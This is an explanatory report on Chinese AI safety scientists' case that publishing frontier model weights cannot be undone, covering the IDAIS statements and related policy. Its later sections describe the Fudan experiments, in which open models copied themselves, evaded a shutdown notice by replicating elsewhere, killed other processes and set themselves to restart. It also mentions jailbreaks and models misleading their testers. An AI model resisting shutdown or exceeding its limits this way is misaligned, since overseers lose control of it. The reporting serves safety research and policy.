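# Chinese AI safety scientists on why releasing frontier model weights cannot be undone

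## What publishing weights means, and who in China warns about it

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output for any given input. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. For this reason, a number of Chinese AI safety researchers argue that developers should not openly release models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The argument applies directly to Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest downloadable models. Some of these models come close to the frontier, the highest capability that any model has so far reached.

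### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion weights.

Most people have encountered such models in hosted form. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so users never have a copy. They send requests and receive answers through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which connects other software to the model.

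An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese open models, stresses that users can run such a model without the developer's app or API and adapt it to new purposes. Users usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. A company might fine-tune a general model to answer questions about its products, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

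People often call open-weight models "open source", but the stricter sense of that term also requires releasing the training data and code, which would let outsiders retrace how the developer built the model. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers go that far. The difference matters little for the argument about irreversibility, since the weights alone are enough to run and change the model. It matters more for reading Chinese statements, because officials who praise open source are not always talking about weights. When President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, he used a political slogan that dates from a 2017 policy document and seems to cover sharing in a broad sense, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

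Licences can set legal limits on how people use published weights. Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, and DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by 2025 both companies had moved to licences that allow almost any use, modification and redistribution. Even a strict licence only gives the developer grounds for complaint against people it can identify, and it doesn't make the files harder to copy.

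### After the upload

A developer usually uploads the weights to Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes AI models. People download them to their own machines, cloud companies load them onto servers they rent out, and other sites host copies, known as mirrors. Many users fine-tune the model and upload the result as a new model, called a derivative, which others download and alter in turn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these chains often cross national jurisdictions and make it hard to establish who is responsible when a derivative does harm.

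Released weights spread widely, and Chinese models account for much of that spread. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site, and 63% of new derivative models that month were based on Chinese models. By October 2026, roughly 70% of all derivative models on the site were built on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

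These counts of files are a poor measure of how much the models are used. One download can serve a whole company or never be used, and anyone can pass on a copy without going back to Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that no single data source covers everywhere an open model runs.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

The claim that a release cannot be undone combines several losses of control, which have different consequences. Casper and colleagues describe the difficulties behind all of them.

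The simplest reason a release cannot be undone is that a developer can delete only its own upload. Deleting it makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of a model such as gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face.

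A developer that publishes weights also loses control over individual users. The operator of a hosted model can ask customers who they are, refuse some of them and close the accounts of those who break the rules. Using published weights requires no account that the developer could close. A criminal group receives the same files as a hospital, and a developer that later learns of the group's plans cannot remove its copy while leaving the hospital's in place.

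Publishing weights also makes it harder to repair a flaw that nobody noticed before release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version for all its users because the model ran on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but each holder of the old one decides whether to switch. Careful users probably will, but those who value the flaw, for instance because it makes the model easier to misuse, have reason not to. Derivatives that others have already built will also still be based on the old weights.

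Finally, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Requests to a hosted model pass through the company's servers, where staff and automatic filters can look for signs of misuse, but an open-weight model can run on a private machine with no connection to its developer. This also weakens the other remedies, because a developer that cannot observe use may never learn of a flaw that needs repair. Researchers cannot easily count the good uses either, which makes it harder to weigh harms against benefits.

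A hosted model avoids all four losses as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers. If someone stole the files, the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published them. Hosting lets the developer respond to problems, but it does not make a model safe. Users get past the safeguards of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and switching a model off does not reverse harm it has already helped to cause. A company that publishes a model's weights and also runs its own service for the model can respond only on that service. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the US standards agency NIST (2026) noted that users who run the model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

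The largest models need expensive machines, which limits who can run them once their weights are published. But Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Chinese developers, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, have worked hard to make models run efficiently. This lowers the hardware barrier for everyone else. The barrier would also do little to stop a well-funded group, which could rent the computing power it lacked.

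### Why the order of release matters

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. A developer can still keep later models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen-3.7 after years of open releases, but that decision had no effect on the earlier Qwen models that people had already downloaded.

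A developer may not know whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. If it starts with a hosted service or a small group of testers, it can learn more before deciding whether to publish the weights. It cannot take the weights back if it publishes them at once and the model turns out to be dangerous. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend partial access before full release, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans before the weights are public.

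This argument supports caution under uncertainty, but it does not by itself show that any particular model should stay closed. Waiting also delays the benefits of release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that open weights support research, let many outsiders test a model for faults and reduce market concentration. Safety research benefits too. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could study the internals of a system near the frontier. Some users also want the permanence that worries the critics, because a model on their own servers stays available even if the supplier withdraws it or the supplier's government intervenes.

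A harmless model would never need to be recalled, so the case against publication also requires that the model can do serious harm that existing models and tools do not already make possible. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over this second premise, while both sides agree that publication cannot be undone.

### The scientists and their institutions

Andrew Yao is the most eminent of the Chinese scientists who warn about advanced AI. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI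 Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech as evidence that he speaks as bluntly at home as abroad. The quoted passage is about AI in general and does not mention weights.

His Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. Another colleague there, the policy scholar Xue Lan, directs the Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chaired the expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021 under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Among other things, the norms call for AI to remain under human control at all times.

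Zeng Yi studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI and signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops AI and tests it for severe risks.

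All five have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Yao and Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and each produced a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series.

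Much of the detailed work comes from two other bodies, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, brings researchers, companies and officials together to discuss AI safety. It publishes a yearly survey of the field in China and a regular newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and runs a platform that rates leading developers' models for risk. At its launch in 2025, the platform covered 15 developers and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). Concordia AI and the laboratory also wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory then applied it to existing models across seven areas of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues, including Zhou, updated the results in February 2026 in a paper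 with the same title.

The China AI Safety and Development Association gives several of these people a common platform. After Britain and the United States created government institutes for AI safety in late 2023, Chinese experts began to press for a counterpart. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward during 2024. The solution was to form a network instead of a single institute, and its founders presented it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The network includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and several bodies close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that its main function was to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. It did not test models itself and placed no binding requirements on Chinese developers,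 so it could not hold back a release. Its leaders said that the government supported them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

### One part of Chinese opinion

These scientists are influential, but they do not speak for all Chinese experts. Some of their concerns are shared more widely. In September 2025, China's leading AI standards body issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the new version responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models and adds the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk. It also keeps the Communist Party's older concern with politically unwelcome content. Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its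 own progress is the problem.

Publishing a model's weights earns a company credit among researchers and attracts developers who build on its work. Once some competitors publish, the rest come under pressure to follow. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Technicians at Moonshot AI told a visitor in May 2026 that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed product, as reported in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A Chinese company may therefore withhold its weights without having accepted the safety argument.

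Meanwhile, Chinese open models have become very good. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open model on one popular user ranking, as of 4 December 2025. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the safety association. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Dialogues' Beijing statement in 2024, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement later that year. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2, which NIST judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

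## 2023–2025: The International Dialogues and the first Chinese report on open release

Zhang Peng and Tang Jie did not commit Z.ai to closed models when they signed the Dialogues' statements, which deal mainly with dangerous AI in general and contain little about weights. The Oxford statement of 2023 and the London statement of 2026 mention open models directly. The Beijing statement of 2024, which sets out red lines for AI, does not, so anyone who cites it against open release has to supply part of the argument themselves.

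The table lists the signatories who work in China. IDAIS publishes the names for the first four meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two signatories for the London meeting.

| Meeting | Signatories working in China | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | Mentioned, under registration |
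| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning | Not mentioned |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Yang Yaodong, Yang Chao, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan | Not mentioned |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Gao Qiqi, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Brian Tse, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Hu Naying | No mention in the organisers' summary |
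| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Mentioned, as irreversible releases |

Yao is the only one of them who signed all five. Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting but is not listed as a signatory there, and the same is true of Zhou Bowen in Shanghai.

### Oxford: registering copies and shutting them down

Nineteen people signed the first statement, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the text in English and Chinese. The signatories recommended that governments require registration of the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability level, "including open-source copies and derivatives". They wanted registration to help governments see risks that governments could not see at the time.

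The proposal assumes that some models above the threshold will circulate openly. Registration would let governments know who holds them, but it would not prevent anyone from publishing weights. A company that sells a service built on a derivative would probably register. The greater worry is someone who runs a downloaded copy in private and could choose not to register.

Another of the Oxford recommendations is harder to reconcile with open release, although it doesn't mention weights. The signatories wanted clear red lines and the immediate termination of any system that crossed one, "including all copies", and they wanted governments to cooperate to create and preserve the capacity to do this. A government can order one company to shut down a hosted model, but to shut down a published one it would have to find every holder in every country. A government that took the recommendation literally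 could not allow the release of any model that might later turn out to cross a red line, because release would destroy the capacity to shut down all copies.

The signatories did not draw that conclusion. They may have meant registration for capable but tolerable open models and termination for much more dangerous systems. They also wanted developers to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that a system would not cross the red lines. Termination would then be a fallback in case the regulators were wrong. Published weights have no such fallback, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence before an open release than before a hosted one.

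In the press release, the Western conveners made the firmest statements about deployment. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems, and Russell said that developers who could not do so should not build or deploy them. Zhang Ya-Qin called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community, but none of these remarks was about model weights.

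In the same month, China's Foreign Ministry called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open source terms", according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024), an American think tank. The quoted passage contains no exception for dangerous models.

### Beijing: the red lines

The second meeting took place in March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as co-host. Thirteen of the 24 signatories worked in China, including the academy's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, its chairman Huang Tiejun and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories described as an incomplete list:

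- An AI system must not be capable of replicating or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
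- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

The signatories again wanted registration, this time to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This is the passage closest to the subject of release, but "distribution" covers selling access to a hosted model as well as uploading weights. They also called for measures against the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies and for broad access to the benefits of AI.

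On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

### From a red line to closed weights

These red lines support an argument for keeping weights closed. If no AI system may copy itself without approval or substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction, then nobody should publish the weights of a system that can do either, because no later order would reach all the copies. Each part of this argument needs some qualification.

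Several of the red lines concern what a system can do. On a literal reading, a model that can launch a devastating cyberattack on its own should not exist on anyone's server. Hosting it would be wrong even without publishing it, so the irreversibility of release would add nothing to the argument. Irreversibility matters when a developer cannot tell whether a model crosses a line, or when a government tolerates a dangerous capability under guard, for example so that security experts can use it for defence. Both situations are more realistic than one in which everybody knows that a model is forbidden.

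Publishing a model's weights can make it easier for the model to copy itself. A hosted model would first have to get its weights out of a protected server. If the weights are public, a model with internet access could download them and would then need only a machine to run them on. Researchers at Fudan University began testing open models for the ability to copy themselves later in 2024. Publication also makes the phrase "explicit human approval" less clear. A developer can decide whether its hosted model may be copied, but anyone who downloads a published model, including a criminal, could give approval. If a criminal's approval counted, the red line would offer little protection.

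A model crosses the weapons red line by "substantially" increasing what people can already do, which is a test of marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another one may add very little. The first developer to release a model at a new level of capability therefore carries most of the responsibility, and later developers can point to the earlier release. The signatories did not specify a baseline, so a series of releases could produce a large increase in risk without any one of them crossing the line.

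The Beijing signatories also said developers should be responsible for showing, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. Testing an open-weight model as uploaded is not enough, because others can fine-tune it and connect it to new tools. The developer has to estimate what skilled strangers might make the model do over several years, and that estimate will sometimes be wrong.

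The claim that no later order can recall the copies is mostly right, but how much this matters depends on the harm. A government could order large platforms to delete a model and cloud companies to stop running it. This would inconvenience casual users, but determined ones would still have their copies. Such an order might do a lot to reduce widespread petty cybercrime, but it would do very little to stop a small group that wants to build a biological weapon, since that group needs only one copy.

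Finally, a developer that withholds its weights achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model. To address this, the signatories proposed that access to global markets should depend on whether a country's regulations met common standards, as determined by an international audit. Without such an arrangement, the red lines give a developer much less reason to withhold a dangerous model once a competitor has published one.

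The inference is therefore strongest for a model that would be the first openly available system to cross a red line, especially if a single copy could do great harm. It is not an argument against open release in general, and the signatories evidently did not think it was. The Beijing Academy, whose leaders signed the statement and co-hosted the meeting, publishes powerful models itself, which is consistent with the statement if it judges those models to be well below the red lines.

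### Concordia AI's report and the paper in Science

In April 2024, Concordia AI published a Chinese-language report on open release, *Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models* (基础模型的负责任开源). It covers the benefits and risks of openly releasing foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) and the alternatives to full release. Judging by its title, Concordia AI was looking for a responsible way to open models rather than trying to stop open release altogether.

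Alternatives to full release differ mainly in how much a developer can still undo. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of the weights. If it instead gives them to vetted researchers under contract, outsiders can study the model closely and the developer knows who has copies, but a single leak would make the weights public. A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep its strongest one hosted, so that only the less capable model is beyond recall. Or it can delay publishing its strongest model until others have had time to prepare. It still could not retrieve the weights, but they might do less damage.

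A month after Concordia AI's report, the journal Science published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024). The 25 authors, who included Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi, argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems and to halt development or deployment if worrying capabilities appear. Until adequate protections exist, they wrote, governments should also be ready to mandate access controls and require security that can withstand state-level hackers.

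The demand for security implies closed weights more directly than the Beijing red lines do. Requiring a company to guard its weights against foreign intelligence services would make no sense if it could then put the same files on Hugging Face. Access controls likewise work only while the developer holds the weights. But the recommendation is about exceptionally capable future systems and powers that governments should have ready. It is not a reason to withhold an ordinary model in 2024, and the restrictions would last only until better protections were available.

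### Venice: a safety case for weights that others can change

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 Dialogue in Venice, sets out a graded procedure for developers to prove that a system is safe. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case" before deployment. This is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve it.

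The signatories did not mention open weights, but several of their proposals are hard to apply to open-weight models. They considered testing before deployment insufficient and wanted monitoring afterwards, including continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour. They also suggested checks that would safely shut a model down if someone ran it in an environment it was not designed for. The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe private use, and anyone who runs the model can leave out the checks. A safety case for open weights therefore could not rely on either measure and would have to show that the model stays safe even after others alter it.

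An open-weight developer could still do part of what the signatories asked, since incident databases and reports on the use of AI in critical systems do not require control over the weights. It could also try to show that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether, leaving nothing for others to unlock. The Venice proposals would therefore make open release above the thresholds much harder but would not rule it out.

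The word "deploying" is a weak point because the signatories did not define it. If it means offering a service, a company could upload a model's weights and claim that whoever runs the model is deploying it. A law based on the Venice text would have to count the upload itself as deployment, because the developer's safety case cannot affect the outcome after that.

### Openness as a way to make AI safer

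In December 2024, Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted a two-day workshop in Beijing where a group of experts discussed how open models could help countries cooperate on safety. The Center for Data Innovation ran the discussion. Its director, Daniel Castro, argued in ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024) that open models offer a good opportunity for such cooperation because they "are already publicly available".

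Castro's point is sound for models already released, because researchers in any country can test them without revealing company secrets. But it does not settle whether a developer should release the next, more capable model. If anything, the fact that earlier releases cannot be undone is a reason to take more care over that decision.

The workshop's statement, which the Center for Data Innovation published, begins with the benefits of open-source AI, including wider access and open collaboration. It then acknowledges that wider access brings distinct risks. The participants called for common methods of reporting incidents and for tests that even countries with strained relations could trust. They also urged governments not to restrict research on the safety and governance of open models. They wanted researchers working on misuse to focus on the marginal risks of making AI widely available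 and on reducing those risks.

They named no capability at which a developer should withhold weights, and they did not discuss whether a release can be undone. They also prioritized risks that are both "high-impact" and "high-likelihood". An engineered pandemic might rank low on such a list because many people consider it unlikely, even though its impact would be enormous. The Dialogues' signatories worry about this kind of event, and they have more reason to when a release is irreversible, because even a small chance of disaster lasts as long as copies of the weights exist.

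It is hard to know whose views the workshop statement represents, because the organisers kept the participants' names confidential and individual participants may disagree with some or all of it. Yang Yaodong, who works at the institute that hosted the workshop, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements earlier that year, but outsiders cannot tell whether he took part in the workshop.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the Dialogues' statements, defended open-source AI at a panel in Paris in February 2025. According to BBC News, she argued that it gives people a better chance to find and solve problems, and she criticised the big American companies for their lack of transparency. Bengio, who sat on the same panel, replied that openness also makes the technology available to criminals, but he granted that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek's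 model than in ChatGPT.

Both of them had a point, because open weights make a flaw easier to discover but harder to repair in every user's copy. Fu's argument is therefore strongest for flaws that users want repaired, and much weaker for a capability that some of them want to exploit.

### Shanghai: models that mislead their testers

The meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 was about deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the Dialogues had until then mostly described dangerous behaviour as a future problem. The Shanghai signatories stated that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for safety assurances from developers, including monitoring before and after deployment, as well as red lines that countries could verify and investment in systems that are safe by design.

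These demands are relevant to open weights, although neither Concordia AI nor the organisers make that connection in their summaries. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on what it learned before publication, and its test results may be too favourable if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. The operator of a hosted model has another chance to notice the problem when people start using it.

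Deception is also a reason to let more researchers examine the weights. They may find signs of it inside a model that do not show in its answers, and a company might be slow to look for them. Researchers can have this access without the weights being published. A developer could first give the weights to several independent teams, then decide about a public release after hearing from them.

Some signatories came from institutions involved in the technical research or in policy. Pan Xudong works at Fudan University, where the self-copying experiments took place. Wei Kai and Hu Naying came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises the government on AI and helps set standards.

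Official plans for open models, however, aimed to regulate how people share AI. The World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the Dialogues' meeting ended, released a governance action plan that included a compliance system for open source and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much effect, because it named no government body to carry it out.

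### London: "irreversible" in the text

In April 2026, at a meeting on AI-assisted attacks at the Royal Society in London, the Dialogues' signatories made the connection between irreversibility and open weights explicit. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release, with a legal compact to make this binding. They wrote that such delays are particularly important for "frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". The Chinese version refers to models that cannot be recalled once released.

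Delaying release makes sense for cyber capabilities because it gives defenders time to prepare. The signatories proposed giving trusted defenders early access to a new model so that they can find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit before others can use it. Attackers will then have fewer weaknesses to exploit when the developer publishes the weights, so the delay is "not necessarily permanent".

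For models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities, the signatories also called for strict access controls, such as checks on users' identity. Nobody can impose such checks on people who already have the weights. The signatories did not say so explicitly, but a developer that followed this recommendation could not release a model's weights while its capabilities were still among the most advanced.

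Biology is a harder case because defences such as air filtration, antiviral drugs and screening synthetic DNA orders take much longer to put in place than a software fix. Until these defences mature, the signatories wanted only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data. They recommended that developers of open-weight frontier models filter the training data to remove texts with dangerous biological knowledge, but did not conclude that such models should disappear. Filtering keeps this knowledge out of the weights, while training a model to refuse leaves it in. Someone who has the missing data could still add it by fine-tuning, so the signatories also asked governments to help protect the most worrying datasets. They called filtering one of the few measures available for open weights, useful for slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities but not sufficient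 in the long run.

The statement is urgent partly because its signatories forecast that, within a year, people with minimal resources would gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They did not explain how they arrived at this forecast. They were more measured about biology, writing that, as of mid-2025, AI systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

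Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed the London statement, which shows directly that they see irreversibility as a reason to delay some open releases. Previously, readers could only infer this from general red lines. The statement leaves governments and developers to decide how capable a model must be before the delay applies.

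## 2024–2026: Experiments on models that copy themselves

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had copied themselves. Participants at the Dialogues' Beijing meeting had declared self-copying a red line for AI systems nine months earlier. Neither model was among the strongest of its time. The claim matters for open release because a developer could not switch off a published model that spread by itself. But a model that can copy its files to another machine may still be far from able to keep running there without human help, and researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves far more than whether the copies can keep running.

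### Two models on one machine

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which each have a little over 70 billion weights. A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected each model to a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. They told each system to make a running copy of itself on the local device, without telling it how, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second running system that had the same functions as the first and did not depend on it.

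Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. In a typical success, the system looked through its own files, identified the programs it consisted of, wrote a plan and revised it when a step failed, sometimes taking more than 30 steps. In one of the odder failures, after many unsuccessful attempts, the system shut down the program that ran its own model and so stopped running. Neither model refused the task in any trial, which suggested to Pan and colleagues that the developers had not trained them to refuse it.

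Ten trials per model are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%, so the study can't establish that Qwen is much better at copying itself than Llama. But the researchers recorded fourteen successes, and one sound success is enough to show that a model can copy itself.

The researchers also tried two variations. In one, they added code that told the system to copy itself when someone tried to shut it down, and the copy kept running after the original stopped. In the other, they asked the system to pass the instruction on to its copy, and it did. They describe successful runs of both variations but don't give success rates. In both, a person had given the system its goal.

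The team ran the scored trials on a single isolated machine with eight data-centre processors, where the copy started up beside the original. Its first trials, which used compressed versions of the models on two machines on a local network, had also succeeded, but the team switched to the isolated machine as a security precaution.

OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models, o1 and Gemini 1.0, could not complete tasks of this kind. Pan and colleagues credited their different result to the scaffold, which made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still did not know. They did not run o1 or Gemini, because a copy of a system built on o1 would still send its requests to OpenAI's server, and OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by switching that server off. This is the most direct account in the Fudan work of what open weights change, but the researchers used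 it to explain why they tested open-weight models and did not argue from it against releasing them.

They noted that millions of developers use the open models Llama and Qwen, and concluded that the risk was severe and society should act immediately. They proposed that developers remove texts about language models and scaffolds from the training data, edit existing models to remove the tendency to self-replicate, and train future ones to refuse. They also called for international cooperation, but did not propose keeping weights closed.

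None of these remedies affects the copies of Llama and Qwen that people have already downloaded. Refusal training also does little for a new open-weight model if users can train the refusals away. Filtering the data would probably last longer, but Pan and colleagues conceded that it would make models worse at programming, which is one of their main uses.

### Thirty-two models

Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the team's test to 32 models, again with ten trials each. The copy now had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like another computer, rather than on the same system. The AI system had to request the container with login details that the researchers supplied, move its own weights and program files there, install missing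 software and start the copy. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours for this and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper's discussion gives the number as nine. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen 2.5 14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three.

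Systems built on more capable models tended to copy themselves successfully more often. The correlation between a system's success rate and its model's average score on LiveBench, a public test of general skills, was 0.69, and no model that scored 39 or less succeeded. Success correlated most strongly with language and programming scores. Self-copying therefore looks like a by-product of skill with computers, and a developer could hardly remove it without damaging skills that customers want. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, and they are unlikely to do worse on the same task.

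Pan and colleagues also ran three harder scenarios with a single model, Qwen 2.5 72B. In the first, they left a notice on the system's machine that an upgrade would permanently shut the system down. The system copied itself elsewhere, although nobody had told it to replicate. In the second, the target machine lacked software or disk space, or other programs occupied the network ports that the copy needed. The system installed the missing software, shut down the programs in its way and deleted files to make room. In the third, the researchers told it to prevent its program from being killed, and it set the program to restart automatically.

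The researchers take the upgrade scenario as evidence that self-replication can occur spontaneously when a system's long-term goal conflicts with what people want. But they had instructed the system to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, and making a copy is one way to follow that instruction. A single run with such a strong hint is weak evidence of a will to survive. It is better evidence that a careless instruction could cause copying that nobody intended.

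The Fudan University team's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, presents the results as a scientific achievement as well as a danger, and promises benefits for planetary exploration and synthetic biology. It quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French safety organisation CeSIA, as saying that AI had crossed one of the few relatively clear red lines.

The line is less clear than he suggests. The Beijing statement forbids systems that can copy themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers asked for the copy and provided the machine, which are forms of approval and assistance. But nobody showed the models how to do it, and a system that can copy itself on request can presumably also do so when something else prompts it. The experiments support the claim that the line has been crossed on this second reading, but not on the first.

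### Copying without an instruction to copy

For a July 2025 report, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI systems would copy themselves without being asked. Each system ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of linked computers, and had to restore normal response times when too many requests came in. The instruction did not mention copying, but engineers routinely deal with an overloaded service by starting more copies of it, and the system had a manual for the software that controls the cluster.

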